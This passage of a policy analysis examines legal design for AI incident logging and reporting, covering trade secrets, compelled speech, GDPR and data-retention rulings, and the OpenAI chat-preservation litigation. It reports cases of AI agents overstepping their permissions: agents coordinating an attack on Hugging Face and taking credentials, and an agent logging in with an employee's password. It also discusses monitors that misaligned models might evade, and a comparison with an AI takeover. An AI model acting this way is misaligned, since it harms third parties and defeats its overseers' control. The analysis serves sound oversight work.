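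Contracts can keep former staff quiet too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. A reporting law should make such terms unenforceable against anyone who tells an authority about an incident.

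## Trade secrets and security-sensitive details

A company that reports an anomaly may still refuse to disclose the log behind it, usually arguing that the log contains trade secrets or that publishing it would help attackers. A law should deal with these arguments separately. A stolen password in the log is dangerous to publish even though it was never the developer's trade secret. A training method may be very valuable to a rival but harm nobody except the developer if it leaks.

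### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Directive 2016/943 sets three conditions for a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or be able to get it readily. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US definition, in section 1839 of Title 18 of the federal code, is very similar. It requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

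| Part of the log | Plausibly secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Usually | They cost a lot to develop, and rivals could use them |
| Reasoning traces | In bulk | Rivals could train on them, but a short extract reveals little |
| Tool design | Partly | The code may be secret, but the fact that an agent can send email isn't |
| System prompt | Sometimes | It may contain business rules, but some companies publish theirs |
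| Times, accounts and commands | Rarely | They describe one event, and the system's owner may have them too |
| The fact that an incident occurred | Hardly ever | It gives a rival nothing to copy |

System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, are the hardest to classify. Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps, and xAI published Grok's after the chatbot's remarks about South Africa, so a company would struggle to claim that all system prompts are valuable because they are secret. But the wholesaler's instructions to its agent might include the largest discount it will offer a restaurant, which its competitors could use against it.

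A company would have a weak argument that even the fact of an incident is a trade secret, because the victim often knows about the incident too. Hugging Face, for example, could not have stolen OpenAI's secret by noticing an intruder on its own servers. In the company's favour, the EU directive's preamble says information can have commercial value if disclosing it would harm the holder's financial interests, and news of a break-in might well do that.

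A log can also contain other companies' secrets. OpenAI's agents took confidential data from Hugging Face, so some of the most sensitive material in the agents' trajectories may not have been OpenAI's to publish. The law should give the owners of such material a chance to request redactions before anything is published.

Calling something a trade secret doesn't exempt it from a reporting law. The directive expressly allows rules that require companies, for reasons of public interest, to reveal trade secrets to the public or to authorities.

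### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Publication destroys a trade secret for good. A regulator that must keep the information confidential can use it without destroying its value.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure. Article 55 extends this protection to what developers of the most capable models submit. Members of the public can request documents from the Commission, but it must normally refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. These rules don't obviously explain why the Commission wouldn't say when it received OpenAI's report on DseWiki, since a filing date is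 not a trade secret.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety frameworks and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are entirely exempt from the state's public records law, so the exemption covers basic details such as the date of an incident as well as trade secrets such as training methods. The Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymized annual summary.

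The federal Freedom of Information Act would apply if Congress required companies to report to a federal agency, as Congressman Moran's bill proposes. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Lower courts had asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

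Under that test, a company that never publishes its trajectories would have a good claim to keep them from the public, whether or not a competitor could use them. But a federal appeals court held in 2023 that information isn't "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a business, so a bare account of an incident might not qualify for the exemption. Congress could avoid years of litigation by listing the fields that the agency must publish.

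### Whether compelled disclosure takes property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data so that it could sell pesticides, and objected when the law allowed the agency to publish the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

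The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose the data and submitted it anyway, so it could not reasonably expect secrecy. An AI law should therefore say at the outset what will become public. Even when disclosure is a taking, the usual remedy is compensation, which doesn't stop the disclosure.

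AI developers have a somewhat better argument than Monsanto did, because they generally don't need a government licence to sell a model, so a court could find it harder to say that they had accepted disclosure in exchange for one. Illinois comes close to such an exchange. From 2027, according to METR, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate one of its most capable models there.

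A drug-pricing case from Oregon may settle some of this. Oregon requires drug makers to report prices and revenue for certain medicines, and the state may publish a trade secret only if it decides that doing so is in the public interest, according to PYMNTS. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the industry's claim that the law takes property. The trade association PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. In June the court asked for the federal government's view, as Scherer (2026) reported in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*. In 2002, by contrast, another appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

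### Whether a report is compelled speech

Companies also argue that disclosure requirements violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. The result often depends on how closely a court examines the law. Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, the government may generally require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and it usually loses.

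Courts can block disclosure requirements, as the Ninth Circuit did in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that this probably compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects, applied strict scrutiny and blocked those parts of the law.

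On 9 November 2026 the same court drew a more useful distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two Californian climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the state can probably make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts that bear on investment. It probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or their own assessments of climate risk. The ruling was preliminary and divided. The dissenting judge would have blocked all emissions reporting, reasoning that information doesn't become commercial speech just because investors find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

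By this reasoning, a law could safely require the wholesaler to report that its agent logged in to the carrier's system at a certain time with an employee's password. It would be riskier to require a developer to say whether the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does for deception by a model. A duty on developers to report what customers' agents do might also resemble the rule on suppliers' emissions, though that comparison is weaker because the customer's agent runs on the developer's own product.

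The judges also gave weight to studies finding that companies required to report their emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. No such study exists for AI incidents, so a state defending an AI law would have to rely on evidence from other areas, such as mining and data breaches.

The first direct test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary, covering 12 topics, of their training data. LawAI, a research organisation, notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes property and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a district judge applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI had not identified a particular secret it would lose and had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block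 California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the law was still in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.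 A ruling based only on trade secrets would do much less damage to those laws, because they let developers withhold trade secrets from the public.

### When a trajectory is a set of instructions

The security argument is strongest soon after an attack. OpenAI reported the flaw in JFrog's server software to the company on 6 July. If someone had published the agents' trajectories that week, anybody could have followed the same steps against other companies that used the software. An attacker wouldn't have needed to understand the steps, because another agent could have read them and carried them out.

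Most of this danger passes once companies have fixed the flaw and replaced the passwords. Security researchers have long given software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. Some methods have no quick fix, though, and a prompting technique that bypasses a model's safeguards may work on several companies' models for a long time. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a developer's safeguards could help misaligned models, as well as human attackers, evade them. A published account of what a monitor misses could end up in the training data of the next model it has to check.

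The other worry is that a rival could copy a model by training its own on the original's reasoning traces. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw traces of its o1 model in 2024. The following year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an openly released model on only 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

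An investigation file like the one OpenAI gave METR contains full traces, so publishing all of it could greatly help a rival copy the model. But Muennighoff and colleagues started with a capable model and chose their questions carefully, while an incident file contains whatever the agents happened to be doing. The risk of copying is a good reason not to publish the whole file, but it doesn't justify withholding the file from an investigator or keeping a few revealing sentences from the public.

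### What each remedy loses

Tiered access, as in Charnock and colleagues' proposal for internal models, gives the public an outline, the regulator more detail and a few investigators the full log. Anthropic and OpenAI set some precedent by giving British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. But people who can't see the full log have to trust those who can. The full log, including the raw traces, should stay with the companies, and investigators should copy only what a particular case needs.

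Delayed publication suits security problems better than trade secrets, which may stay valuable for years. During the delay, other companies won't know to look for the same fault in their own systems, so the regulator should warn those at risk privately. The delay also needs a fixed end, because a company that can wait until it has finished its repairs has a reason to finish them slowly. Ninety days seems a sensible default, with extensions only if the regulator agrees that publication would still be dangerous.

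Summaries protect nearly all sensitive information, but they can leave out whatever made the incident worth studying. A summary of the Hugging Face attack might mention that agents exceeded their permissions during a test but omit their mistaken belief about the scorer, which explains much of what they did. The company also writes the summary itself and may leave out even harmless details, as Tesla did in its crash reports.

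Inspection on the company's premises keeps the log in one place. According to METR, Illinois will let developers require this for their yearly audits and limit copying. But inspectors lose time and independence, as METR did at OpenAI. They may have to use the company's computers, they can't easily compare its logs with another company's, and they may think of the right question only after they have left. An official investigator should be able to return, bring its own tools and take copies of the evidence that supports its findings.

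Under all these remedies, someone still has to decide what is sensitive, and at first that will usually be the company. Illinois's attorney general and emergency agency will receive the redacted version of each audit report and may ask to see the rest, but they will ask only if they suspect that something important is missing. For incidents, the regulator should get the unredacted report from the start, and the company should have to justify each passage it wants to keep from the public. The public should always learn, after a delay if necessary, the date, the systems affected, what the agent did in outline and whether the company has repaired the fault, since a rival could not learn how to build a model from any of these facts.

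## Personal data in logs

Removing every trade secret from a log would still leave most of the sensitive personal information in it. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people.

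Agents add material to the logs that no user typed. The wholesaler's agent found the carrier employee's password by searching the clerk's mailbox, and it might have opened forty other emails before finding it, all of which would be recorded in the trajectory. One could be a driver's sick note, and another a restaurant owner's apology for paying late during his divorce. The reasoning trace might also include a guess, possibly wrong, about why the driver keeps missing work. The driver and the restaurant owner may never have used an AI model, and they can't ask a company to delete copies they don't know about.

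### How the GDPR applies to a log

Three principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply directly to logging. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the company to the data it needs for those purposes. Storage limitation bars it from keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to.

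A duty to log everything is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, data minimisation and storage limitation. Keeping logs in case a model behaves anomalously is barely a specific purpose. At the rate Anthropic found in its review, a company would store about 23,500 runs for each one that an investigator needed. Because some incidents take months to discover, the company would have to store those runs for months.

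The GDPR also requires a legal basis for handling personal data. A company that keeps logs for safety reasons today would often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the log, who can object. If a statute required the logs, the company could instead rely on compliance with a legal obligation. The right to object would then no longer apply, and the right to have data erased would not cover data the statute required the company to keep.

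A statute requiring logging would have to be proportionate to a legitimate aim under Article 6(3) of the GDPR. The legislature, rather than the company, would weigh that aim against users' privacy, and a court could review the result. Data about health, religion or sex life needs further justification and safeguards. Only EU or member state law counts as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a Californian logging law would not give a company this basis for keeping a German user's chats.

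The EU AI Act does not resolve the conflict. It requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

### How the EU's telecoms retention law fell

In 2006 the EU ordered telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years, for use against serious crime. 5RB's *CJEU declares Data Retention Directive invalid* explains that the records showed whom a customer had contacted, how, when, where and how often, but not the content of the communications.

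On 8 April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's highest court declared the Data Retention Directive invalid. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), describes a "particularly serious interference" with privacy and data protection that went beyond what was strictly necessary. The ruling applied from the date the directive came into force, according to SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014).

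The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But it objected that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime, including doctors and lawyers with duties of secrecy. It also objected that the directive set no clear limits on which officials could see the records, didn't require a court to approve access, and set storage periods without regard to how useful each kind of data was.

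Many national retention laws stayed in force. Tele2, a Swedish phone company, stopped keeping the records within days of the ruling, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. On 21 December 2016, the court held in *Tele2 Sverige* that a country can't require general and indiscriminate retention, even to fight serious crime. A country can require targeted retention if it limits the data, the means of communication, the people and the period to what is strictly necessary. A court or independent body must normally approve access to the data first.

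*La Quadrature du Net*, decided on 6 October 2020, set out the permitted forms of data retention in more detail. A country may order general retention for a limited time when it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, it may order retention for particular places or categories of people, and it may order companies to preserve data they already hold. The court set looser limits on retaining internet addresses and customers' identities.

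Two later rulings are useful for designing an AI log. In 2022 the court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten, so a short retention period doesn't make a rule that covers everybody lawful. In 2024 it let France require general storage of internet addresses, even to pursue online copyright infringement, provided that companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody could use them to build a detailed picture of someone's private life.

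AI logs would serve a milder purpose than telecoms records, since investigators would be examining a product and not its users. But the logs would be more sensitive, because they would contain everything said in a conversation. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice said that the Data Retention Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it didn't cover the content of communications. A law that made every provider keep every conversation for six months would therefore probably fail a legal challenge in the EU, even if its sponsors promised to deny the police access.

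### The order to keep deleted chats

The American precedent began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright. In January 2025 the newspaper asked the court to stop OpenAI deleting ChatGPT conversations that might show copying. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all conversations, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the ones users wanted deleted.

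On 13 May, still without a clear answer, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to keep and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and outputs sent to paying software customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

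OpenAI argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. On 16 May, Wang declined to change the order and repeated a hypothetical from January, in which a user got round the newspaper's paywall through ChatGPT, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted everything. If people with something to hide delete more than others, the conversations that remain aren't representative. Her point also applies to anomalies, because a deployer whose agent has used a stranger's password has a good reason to delete the record of that run.

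At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set apart, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep new data from accounts linked to certain websites, wherever the users were. The document doesn't explain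 the European exception, but data protection law is the most likely reason.

The second dispute was over how many conversations OpenAI had to give the publishers, who wanted 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then in October 2025 proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's outputs copied the publishers' work.

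Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he agreed that even unrelated chats could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. He also agreed that three safeguards were enough: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order on how the parties used the evidence. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had shared their data voluntarily.

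That reasoning holds for somebody who types into ChatGPT, but not for the driver whose sick note an agent opened, since he gave OpenAI nothing. Stein also applied a lenient test, finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), so another judge could strike the balance differently.

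In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, reported that the parties had yet to discuss the privacy safeguards.

The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the original order. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting chats and therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million. Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating the order. Whichever side is right, the publishers needed a year of argument and a second round of testimony to reach this stage. A logging law would need a quicker way to check that a company has stopped its scheduled deletions.

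The case shows that other people will ask for conversations once they are stored, although a temporary order against one company in one lawsuit is not legal authority for a permanent duty on a whole industry. Someone who asked ChatGPT about an illness could hardly have expected a newspaper's lawyers to want the chat. Employers, divorcing spouses and the police would make similar requests for a safety log. A logging law should therefore allow the log to be used only to investigate the model's behaviour and to decide the claims of people harmed by it.

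### Which logging duties could survive

The easiest feature to defend in Europe would be a trigger that requires a company to stop deleting the records of a run once it receives an alert or a credible complaint about it. *La Quadrature du Net* similarly allows a country to freeze data that companies already hold. But a freeze cannot recover deleted data, and records kept for only 30 days would often be gone by the time anyone complained.

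Some standing retention is therefore necessary, and the law could limit it by risk. It could cover agents that can act on outside systems without anyone's approval and exclude ordinary chatbots, so a chatbot conversation about a rash, for example, would not have to be retained. This resembles targeted retention, although the court's examples of targeting were people and places, and nobody has tested whether a category of software would qualify.

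The law could also let companies keep times, model versions, tool names and permissions for longer than the text, because they reveal less. These fields can still reveal sensitive information, such as a call to a cancer clinic's booking page. For documents, the wholesaler could log a hash of each email that the agent opened and a note of where to find it, instead of storing a second copy. This works only if the original survives, so the wholesaler would have to keep any email that the agent had relied on.

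Lawmakers should base the period on how long detection takes. The slow discoveries of 2026 support about six months, and if detection gets faster, the period should shrink. A duty along these lines might look like this:

| Kind of run | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Fixed fields, without the text | Six months |
| Agent that can act on outside systems | Fixed fields and text, under restricted access | Six months |
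| Any run after an alert or credible complaint | Everything that still exists | Until the investigation ends |
| Developer's own tests | Everything except the bulkiest data | Two years |

The second row is the most open to challenge. If most office software soon contains such an agent, the targeted category will cover nearly everybody, and the law will start to resemble the one the court struck down in 2014.

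### Tests that hold few users' data

The privacy objection is much weaker for a developer's own tests. The agents in ExploitGym were attacking practice targets, and most of the text in their trajectories came from the agents themselves. OpenAI could store such runs for years with little effect on anyone's privacy. Even so, a National Law Review summary of the federal guidance on such tests advises companies to reconcile the guidance's advice on keeping evidence with their data minimisation duties before an incident happens.

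Personal data also gets into tests, since developers may build them from real users' conversations. An agent that escapes can also bring back other people's data, as OpenAI's agents did when they took credentials and confidential files from Hugging Face. The developer should store that material separately, restrict access and tell the owner, rather than delete it at once, because the owner needs to know what the agent took.

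Many of the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests, so a legislature that wanted to start small could require logs only from tests. It would get some of the most useful logs with the least intrusion on privacy, and it wouldn't first have to settle the dispute over customers' conversations.

### Redaction and pseudonyms

OpenAI used an AI tool to redact names, addresses and other identifying details from its 20 million conversations before delivering them in December 2025. According to the News Plaintiffs, the tool made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

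Redaction can easily ruin a log of an anomaly. If a tool blacked out every name in the wholesaler's trajectory, a reader could no longer tell whether the agent had logged in as the clerk or as somebody else, which is what the investigation is meant to establish.

Pseudonyms, like the coded customer numbers in the US share-trading database, avoid that problem. A reader can see that the agent was working for Person 1 and logged in as Person 2, while the list of names stays in a separate file. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that such data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone, though it still does for whoever holds the list. A regulator could therefore read many trajectories without learning whose they were.

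The text of a log can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with each name replaced by a number. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. An agent's trajectory contains far more text than a search history, so a pseudonymous log still needs restricted access.

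### How aggregation hides a rare anomaly

A company can also study conversations in bulk without staff reading them. In 2024, Anthropic described a tool for this called Clio. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still reveal too much.

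A tool like Clio works well for finding common patterns. OpenAI could have used one to detect that its model had begun to flatter people or mention goblins, because those habits appeared in a very large number of chats. Such a tool is poor at finding rare events, partly because of its privacy protections.

Suppose a similar tool analyses a million agent runs and shows staff only groups of at least 50. At the rate in Anthropic's review, about 43 of them would be problem runs, too few to form a group of their own. The tool would probably group the wholesaler's run with a couple of thousand others under "rearranging deliveries", since that is what the clerk asked for. The run's summary might not mention the borrowed login, because the model had instructions to leave out private details.

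Even if the summaries did mention unauthorised access and the tool gathered all 43 runs into one group, staff would never see the group because it would be seven runs short of the minimum. Lowering the minimum to five would reveal it, but would also reveal many small groups that describe identifiable people with unusual problems. The company could instead have a model check every run for unauthorised logins, but someone would have to think of that check beforehand and then open the individual runs that the model flagged.

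Differential privacy replaces the minimum group size with a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to each figure before publication, so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. A setting called epsilon limits the difference. Including or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, where e is about 2.72. A smaller epsilon requires more noise.

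For a weekly count of problem runs, with epsilon set at 1 and no more than one run per person, the standard method adds noise that exceeds five in either direction less than 1% of the time. A rise in the true count from 1,000 to 2,750 would still be obvious. But if a regulator investigated whenever the published count was 1 or more, it would miss a week's only real case half the time, and it would open an investigation in about 18% of weeks with no cases. The method can't do much better at this setting, because it is designed to hide whether any one person's record is there. It is suitable for public statistics on common faults, but not for finding a single agent with a stolen password.

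### Sealed logs and zero retention

A sealed log keeps the full text but makes it hard to access. The software encrypts each trajectory, and the company shares control of the key with an outsider, such as a court-appointed body, so that neither can read anything alone. An investigator needs a legal order that names particular runs. This would answer the court's complaint in *Digital Rights Ireland* about uncontrolled access, but not its complaint about storing everybody's data, because encrypted personal data is still personal data while someone can decrypt it.

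Nobody can search a sealed log without opening it, so the company has to scan each run before sealing it. If the carrier complained four months later, an investigator might want to know whether other agents had also used strangers' passwords. The key holders could open the logs on an isolated computer, run a new detector over them, and release only the runs it flagged. The investigator should choose the detector, or at least test it. OpenAI offered to search the 20 million chats itself, but the publishers would have had no good way to check what it had missed.

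Zero retention protects privacy better than any of these methods, since a company can't leak or hand over what it never stored. OpenAI told customers in 2025 that the court's order didn't affect those who used its API with zero retention. A hospital whose AI agent reads patients' files has good reason to want such terms, and a law that banned them would make AI companies store copies of those files.

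The hospital could keep the sealed trajectory, while the host kept only the fixed fields. The hospital already holds the patients' files and has a duty to keep them confidential, so storing the log in its own systems would expose the patients' data to few new people. It would have to pay for the storage and keep the logs outside the systems it lets the agent search, since the agent may be able to open anything there.

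## The case for a legal duty and the objections to it

Keeping logs and searching them costs companies money and exposes some private data, so the case for compulsion has to justify both. It has five premises:

1. Minor anomalies usually come before serious failures.
2. Providers hold evidence that nobody else can obtain.
3. Without compulsion, they disclose too little or too late.
4. Regulators can act on what they receive.
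5. The burden is proportionate to the danger.

Parts of the duty could still be justified without all five. If regulators couldn't use the reports, there would be little point in sending them, but the wholesaler should still have to warn the carrier, because the carrier can change a password without a regulator's help.

### Small anomalies and serious failures

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that small anomalies precede serious incidents. OpenAI's staff saw agents using improvised message boards in May and June, and in July agents used one to organise the attack. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees the attack as a warning of something much worse. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes his view that it followed almost the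 same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The resemblance doesn't show that agents would go on to attempt a takeover.

After a disaster, anyone can find an earlier warning, but most anomalies, like OpenAI's goblins, do not lead to disaster. Suppose companies report 1,000 near misses in a year, and 20 of them have the same cause as that year's one serious failure. An official who reads one report at random has a 2% chance of picking a relevant one. But if officials sort all the reports by cause, the group of 20 could stand out. The argument therefore depends on serious failures having precursors, even if most precursors never lead to serious failure. Hoefer adds that a collection of near misses could reveal which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm.

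AI regulators don't yet have such a collection, so this premise depends mostly on a few incidents and on experience in aviation and nuclear power.

### What only providers know

Outsiders cannot always investigate an incident without the developer's records. They found several of the 2026 incidents without help from the developers, but mostly they found what agents had done on public pages. Only OpenAI could confirm whose agents had edited DseWiki or supply the trajectories that explained the attack on Hugging Face. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a handful of companies had most of the technical expertise and that the government was still catching up.

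Even officials who oppose broad regulation accept this premise. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government wouldn't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force is considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims independently, which would be difficult without the companies' records.

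### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Companies have disclosed a good deal without a clear legal duty. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR investigate. Anthropic searched its old runs and published what it found. It also told the US government about the 20 visa applications its model had filed. Fischer and Presta treat such reports as a sign that companies are governing themselves more. The public also learned more from these reports than it might have from compulsory ones, since California and the EU keep much of what companies report confidential.

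But the companies chose what to describe and when. OpenAI and Google each waited a month or more to disclose one of its incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" (ARI, 2026).

Most of the detailed voluntary reports of anomalous model behaviour came out while legislators were considering stricter rules, so they are a poor guide to what the same companies would disclose once that pressure was gone. Voluntary disclosure has been uneven rather than rare, and a legal duty would matter most for companies that have so far published little.

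### Whether a duty would discourage testing

A duty to report a model's dangerous abilities could discourage companies from testing for them, because a company that doesn't test is less likely to find any. Congressman Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), partly guards against this. It exempts an attempt to evade oversight if a test designed to provoke such behaviour was the only cause, the model isn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in real use. OpenAI probably couldn't have relied on this exemption in July, because its test was designed to make agents attack practice targets, not another company.

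The exemption doesn't cover dangerous abilities. Under the bill, a developer would have seven days to report that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers learn this largely through tests, so a company that skipped the weapons test might have nothing to report. An Anthropic spokesperson said in September that the company would continue to "aggressively test our models", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, but a less careful company might choose to test less.

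The remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), another pending bill, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside organisations to assess how they monitor and reduce catastrophic risks. The assessors would report at least every six months and could notice if a company had stopped monitoring.

### Whether regulators could use the reports

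The EU's AI Office has wide legal powers but had only about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks that is far too few. An EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology.

The US government has similar shortages. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of a June executive order on AI, has a few dozen staff, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

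Moran's bill could easily produce more reports than a small office could study closely, because it sets no minimum severity for reporting a model's attempt to get unauthorised access. At the rate in Anthropic's review, ten million runs would contain about 425 problem runs, though that rate comes from tests and may not hold for ordinary use. If a full investigation took three people two months, a team of ten could complete 20 a year.

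Regulators don't have to investigate every report, though. They can group short notices by cause and investigate a few cases fully, if the law excludes trivial events and unchecked alerts. They would still need more experts. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, and a similar fee could pay for investigators.

A regulator also needs permission to act on the reports it receives. To encourage candour, Moran's bill would stop federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use the report to enforce the reporting duty or to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The exception for security and safety risks might cover most serious cases, but it is unclear whether the Commerce Department could use it to make a company stop a dangerous test.

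### What the duty would cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what logging and reporting would cost.

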